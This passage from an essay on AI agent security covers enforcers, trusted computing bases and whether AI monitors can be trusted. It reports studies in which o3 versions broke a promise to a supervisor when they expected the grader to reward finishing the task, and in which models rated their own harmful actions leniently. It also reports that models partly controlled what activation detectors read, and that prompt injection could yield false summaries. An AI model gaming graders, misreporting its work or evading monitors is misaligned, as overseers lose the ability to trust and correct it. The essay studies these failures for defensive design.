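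Muruaga tested the enforcer without relying on the model's judgement by assuming that the attacker had already manipulated the model successfully. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The enforcer cut the rate of data theft in AgentDojo from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. It also reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. 99% of the checks took no more than about a quarter of a millisecond, so speed was not a problem.

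Attacks that destroyed or manipulated data were harder to stop. Muruaga had the enforcer compare each action with a task description that the user had declared beforehand. This cut the success rate of destruction attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. An enforcer can rule out a listed combination completely, but a fraudulent payment may look just like the payments the task requires.

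### Where the trusted computing base ends

A component belongs to the TCB if its failure could break the security policy, but designers of agent systems apply this test differently.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a kernel that limits what agents may do and keeps a tamper-evident record of their actions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs agents inside hardware-protected virtual machines. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that controls agents' access to models, tools and memory. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) surveys attacks on agents and defines a TCB for a typical agent.

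| Source | Conventional parts of the TCB | Where the AI models are |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Vu | Parser, policy checker, labelling software, tool adapters, log | Outside |
| Muruaga | Identity, policy and approval services, signed policy, log | Outside |
| Zhang | Kernel, including its log, budgets and permission checks | Outside |
| Bodea and colleagues | Protected hardware, software that runs and supervises agents | Untrusted until measured |
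| Zou and colleagues | Identity registry, agent kernel, three interfaces, part of the host's kernel, cryptography | Agent's own model outside, classifiers inside |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Tool sandboxes, stored credentials, index of private documents | Weights and system prompt inside |

A TCB that leaves out the model can still be large or poorly examined. Muruaga's reference implementation has only about 2,500 lines of Python, but the TCB also includes the services that identify users and approve actions. Zhang calls PunkGo's kernel "verified", yet lists machine-checked verification as future work. If the agent can find a forgotten password and log in to a service directly, the enforcer also fails Anderson's requirement that every access go through it.

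Omega measures a model the way a computer measures its software at start-up, then assumes that the model behaves accordingly. The measurement can confirm which model is running, but not whether a prompt injection will work on it, so Omega also checks agents' actions against policies. It depends on AMD and Nvidia hardware of the kind that researchers have broken with physical attacks, and its threat model excludes such attacks.

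AgentKernel uses one language model to screen incoming text for attempts at manipulation and another to judge whether doubtful actions fit the user's goal. Zou and colleagues leave both out of their formal list of the TCB but concede, when discussing limitations, that they belong in it. They also say that the TCB is large and that nobody yet knows how well the classifiers withstand attack. Fixed rules and restrictions on system calls would still limit the damage from a wrong judgement, and Zou and colleagues ask whether these conventional checks could replace the classifier that judges actions. Full tests of AgentKernel's security and performance are still to come.

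Dehghantanha and Homayoun put the model's weights and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) inside the TCB, while also calling the model an "untrusted code generator". Each description fits a different policy, because an enforcer removes a model from the TCB only for the rules that the enforcer can check. Whatever the model does, an enforcer can stop agents from opening another user's files, so the model is outside the TCB for that policy. If the policy also requires accurate answers and sensible purchases, the system depends on the model for those, so the model is inside the TCB.

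### Harm through permitted actions

The main objection to enforcers is that they can check permissions and the flow of data, but many harms come from the content of permitted actions. An agent allowed to answer customers' emails can give a customer dangerous advice, and an agent allowed to edit a program can add a subtle back door. A gate could confirm that an email goes to the right customer and contains nothing confidential, but the advice could still be wrong. CaMeL has the same gap. Text hidden in the meeting notes cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent then delivers to the right person.

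One line of algebra defines the danger for the car, but nobody has a comparable definition of a misleading summary. Designers of enforcers mostly accept this limitation. Bhattarai and Vu say that their gate prevents unauthorised actions but not harmful uses of authorised ones. Muruaga calls the limit the "alignment boundary", beyond which the enforcer does not check whether a permitted action is the right one.

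An enforcer can still limit how much harm permitted actions do. Muruaga's design caps irreversible effects and total cost, and requires approval for high-impact actions. PunkGo gives each agent a budget and can hold an action until a person approves it. An enforcer can apply a £100 limit on payments without judging whether a payment is wise. Such limits work better for payments and file deletions than for advice, because a single sentence of advice may do the damage. A person asked for approval can also consider the meaning of what the agent proposes, but only if they have the time and knowledge to judge it.

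### Specifications and world models

Some researchers reply that people should write the missing specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
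- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right

In the braking example, the equations of motion are the world model, "do not hit the wall" is the specification, and the stopping calculation serves as the verifier.

On this view, a specification can cover one application without defining good behaviour in general. It can forbid some harmless actions to be sure of excluding the dangerous ones. The world model can include uncertainty, so that the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. AI systems could also help write the models and specifications for people to review.

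This approach suits a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already have usable equations and know which states are dangerous. It is much weaker for an agent that writes emails, because to prove that an email will not mislead its reader, the world model would have to predict what the reader will believe and do. If that prediction is wrong, the proof gives false confidence, as the braking calculation does on a wet road.

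Since 2024, the verifier has become much easier to build, as the AI-written proofs about Signal's software show. But those proofs are about programs and processors, which are far easier to describe exactly than people are.

Specifications for agents have so far covered narrower matters than harm. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It aims to verify an agent's plan before the plan runs and to cover "liveness", meaning that required steps eventually happen. A designer could use such a language to require a manager's approval before any payment. The rule would not ensure that the payment was a good idea, or that the agent had described it honestly to the manager. Checking that automatically would require the enforcer to interpret language, which would bring an AI model back into the TCB.

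## Whether an AI model can be its own final layer

A simple enforcer can't detect dangerous advice in a permitted email, and people can't read everything that AI agents write. Developers therefore often assign this check to a second AI model or to the model that wrote the email. If nothing checks that model's verdict, the model is the final layer.

Suppose an agent answers emails for a heating company and drafts a reply telling a customer to tape down the safety valve on a boiler. Three kinds of monitor might catch the mistake:

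- In self-review, a program asks the model that wrote the reply whether it is safe to send.
- In second-model review, a different model reads the reply and decides.
- An activation detector doesn't read the reply. It reads the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output, and looks for a pattern that has accompanied harmful replies before.

### Six properties of earlier final layers

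Engineers justified leaving kernels, proof checkers and watchdog timers unwatched by pointing to properties that AI monitors mostly lack:

| Property | Self-review | Second-model review | Activation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to examine | No | No | Yes, but the model it reads is not |
| Short specification | No | No | No |
| Protected from what it guards | No | Its weights can be, its input cannot | Its code can be, its input cannot |
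| Fails independently | Least | Partly | Possibly, but developers would have to measure it |
| Safe state on failure | If other code supplies one | If other code supplies one | If other code supplies one |
| Changes little over time | No | Yes, if developers freeze it | Only while the model stays the same |

A language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can print all of them, but nobody can work out from them how the model will judge a reply it has never seen. An activation detector can be much smaller. A common kind, the linear probe, computes

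score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

where the *h*s are activations and the *w*s are fixed weights, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Anyone can check this arithmetic. It is much harder to check that a high score accompanies harmful replies and nothing else, because that is a fact about the large model. The parts of the model that produce the detector's readings therefore belong to the trusted computing base.

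A short specification such as "block dangerous advice" doesn't settle whether to block a reply that is correct for most boilers but wrong for one old model. In practice, developers supply labelled examples, but these don't determine the verdict on the next case either.

Protection is weakest when an agent reviews its own work. If hidden text in a customer's email has manipulated the agent, that text is still in the conversation when the program asks for a review. A second model can run on a separate machine, where the agent cannot change its weights, but it must still read what the agent wrote, which may include the attacker's instructions.

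Conventional code can give all three monitors a safe state by holding each reply until the monitor approves it, so the customer waits if the monitor crashes. Holding replies doesn't help when the monitor approves a bad one, which is the failure to worry about with a language model.

A frozen monitor doesn't wear out, but developers often replace their models. When a model reviews itself, replacing the model also replaces the reviewer. A detector that reads the model's activations has to be retrained, because the same activations may mean something else in the new model.

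### A model reviewing its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own actions more leniently. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, either in the same response or in the next turn. For comparison, models also rated the patches in a new conversation, where each patch was presented as something the user had supplied. The researchers ran tests to find out which patches worked.

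When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a better rating than a broken one. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. The ratings of broken patches rose most, so the bias was worst for the patches a monitor most needs to catch. In another setting, self-review made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself.

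Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The bias was strongest when the model really had produced the action, so developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions can overestimate how well it will review its own.

Starting a new conversation for each review removes the bias caused by the earlier conversation, but the reviewer is still a copy of the author. If training left the model with a wrong idea about safety valves, the copy has it too.

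### Mistakes that different models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model from another company would be a more independent reviewer, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
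|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

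Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. That is still a problem for oversight, because the author and the reviewer will both tend to make a tempting mistake. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure is

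similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

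Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble one another and also deserve high scores. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

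Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. If this continues, the models best able to review an advanced agent will also be the most likely to share its blind spots. The evidence is correlational, comes from multiple-choice tests, and covers models that are now old. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a legal test from October 2026, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

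### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers can have several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence such a panel provides. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With any number of similar judges, the value could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose judges' errors are equally and positively correlated.

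The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

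The same arithmetic applies to monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous replies. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1% of those replies. With a correlation of 0.39, the covariance formula for two programs gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.5%. Adding the second monitor therefore cuts the number of dangerous replies that get through by more than half, compared with the tenfold cut it would give if the misses were independent.

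Whether a panel beats its best member depends on the task. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, but on two other sets of language problems the best member did clearly better. In the Colombian legal test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations for online shopping data did better than every one of its members, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 votes. Adding a model from a new family helped that panel more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

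### Whether models can report their own internal states

A model might make up for its lack of independence if it had information that no outside reviewer has. For example, it might notice that something had interfered with its reasoning. Anthropic first reported experiments on this ability in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the method:

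1. Record a model's activations as it prepares to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. In some trials, add the bread pattern to the activations while the model answers. In the others, change nothing.

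A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then named the word correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Injections did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

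This is good evidence that an internal change can cause an accurate report, but a monitor that misses four out of five cases is a poor final layer. Lindsey had also told the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to output an irrelevant word, which it then said was an accident. When he also injected the matching pattern into the earlier activations, the model said the word was intended. An intruder with access to the activations could therefore corrupt the model's account of its own behaviour.

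Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the detection experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent responses. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models correctly named the injected concept in at most 14% of trials, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. Even this ability is fragile, since at one setting injections also led Qwen to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

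Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether the models detect interference with their activations at all. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Their success on the original test may therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. That sensitivity could still be useful to a monitor, but it might flag a customer's odd but harmless messages as well as attacks.

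False alarms are also a bigger problem in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that the yes-or-no test is unreliable for them because injections can make them say "yes" to everything. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking models which of ten words had received the injection, if any. Three small models chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, but gave false alarms in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection. For one of them, shuffling the digits that labelled the words raised the false-alarm rate from 30% to 87%.

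Training strongly affects a model's ability to detect injections. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that had only its initial training on text reported injections about equally often whether or not there had been one. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses removed the false alarms. Disabling the part of one trained model's activity that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a model trained specifically to detect injections distinguished 100 new ones from clean trials almost perfectly. Developers may therefore be able to get much better self-reports than current models give, but they would have to retest them after every change in training.

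### Faults that learn about the monitor

Training can teach an AI model about its monitor, whereas a cosmic ray is equally likely to corrupt a computer with or without a watchdog. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's outputs, and training reinforces those that score well. If the grader fails to detect some kind of bad output, training can steer the model towards that kind. The model may also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader scores highly and produce it.

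Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves as its developers intended whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following the grader or its developers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than its developers.

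The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish a coding task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
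|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sometimes recalled in its written reasoning that leadership wanted honesty, but broke the promise anyway because it expected the grader to run tests on the code. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The growth of reward-seeking during o3's training was clear on some coding tasks but doubtful on others. The results describe unfinished versions of one model, not the public release of o3. They are still strong evidence that more reinforcement learning can make good behaviour depend on a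 model's prediction of what its grader will reward.

This matters for any monitor, because Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor in everyday use as a grader. A test of the agent and its monitor shows how the agent behaves when it expects a certain kind of check, so the measured failure rate may not apply if the agent later expects a different check or none. The reviewing model was also trained with graders and could have learned to give verdicts that scored well. Developers can reduce the risk by never using the monitor's verdicts to train the agent, though the agent might still learn about the monitor from documents.

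### Reading the activations instead

An activation detector doesn't depend on what a model is willing or able to report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" pattern that changed a model's behaviour. A detector could still read the pattern at the point where the model formed its answer. But no way of asking the model produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, with one small exception of 2.2 percentage points. The model could be trained to name the state without error, so the information was available, but the untrained model didn't report it.

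Detectors have also found signs of reasoning about graders that models did not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a detector picked up such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes from Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. We can't tell from this figure alone how many of the alarms were correct. The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger. Anthropic's probes could distinguish training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were not, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its scores, so the probes were detecting something that influenced what the model did.

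The weak point is that the model produces the activations the detector measures. Lindsey asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and the aquarium pattern appeared in their activations. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. When he told them not to think about aquariums, the pattern was weaker but still above its normal level. So models have some control over what a detector measures, although these models could not fully suppress a pattern on request. Training that rewarded a model for not triggering a detector might teach it to suppress patterns more fully.

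A detector that reads a model's activations can add more to a reviewing model than a second reviewer does, because it uses different evidence. A model that gives bad advice about boilers by mistake may show no sign of deception in its activations, but a reviewer with knowledge of boilers could catch the error. The value of combining them depends on how often both miss the same case, which developers would have to measure for each pair of detector and reviewer.

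### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

The problem of self-trust also has an exact mathematical form. In *Tiling Agents* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied AI agents that build new versions of themselves, which build further versions in turn. They called this tiling, and asked how the original agent can trust that its successors will keep similar goals.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms *T*. It considers switching on a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", and *S*(*b*) for "action *b* is safe". The agent's reasoning then runs into trouble:

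1. The agent knows that its successor will take action *b* only if □*S*(*b*).
2. To conclude that *b* will be safe, the agent needs to prove □*S*(*b*) → *S*(*b*). In words, if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. Löb's theorem implies that if *T* proves □*P* → *P* for some statement *P*, then *T* already proves *P*.
4. The agent can therefore prove what it needs about *b* only if it can already prove directly that *b* is safe.

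The agent would have to check each of its successor's actions in advance, even though the successor was meant to handle situations the agent had not considered. Gödel's limit on what a proof checker can prove about itself is the special case in which *P* is a contradiction. The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the agent can prove sound using its own axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

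Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, would keep their properties over time.

The theorem has little bearing on today's AI monitors. A language model that reviews emails doesn't act on proofs, and its users want a low error rate, not a proof of perfection. The theorem also limits only what a system can prove from its own axioms. People can still gather evidence about the system from outside, as the researchers did when they used one proof assistant to verify another. But avoiding the obstacle doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that is 99% confident in its successor may still be wrong.

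### The case for using a model anyway

The best argument for a model monitor is that it can catch problems that a simple enforcer cannot. A competent model will probably catch the advice about the safety valve, which no list of permissions will. Encouragingly, Khullar and colleagues found that models reviewing code in a new conversation almost always rated working patches above broken ones. Goel and colleagues also note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

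Developers can also measure a monitor's error rate. If it catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous replies, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of that kind. The estimate holds only for replies like those in the test, and an attacker will look for other kinds. Developers also have to test the same combination of agent, monitor and conversation format that customers will use, because changing any of them can change the monitor's performance.

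Littlewood and Rushby's bound can help justify a simple monitor because it depends on the monitor's chance of being perfect. It is almost no use when the monitor is a language model, which almost certainly gives a wrong verdict on some input. Developers can still claim that the model and its monitor rarely fail together, but they have to support that claim by measuring how often they do.

Supporters can fairly add that nobody verifies human overseers either. A company that has staff approve emails relies on their qualifications, spot checks of their work and limits on what each person may approve. Most of these safeguards also work for a model, which doesn't get tired. The main difference is again independence. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the pooled human answers, and the panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for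 the nine models. The simulation ignores habits that particular people share, so real panels might do worse. But a person who misunderstands safety valves approves bad advice only in the emails they review, while the same misunderstanding in a model that reviews every email affects every customer who asks about the valves.
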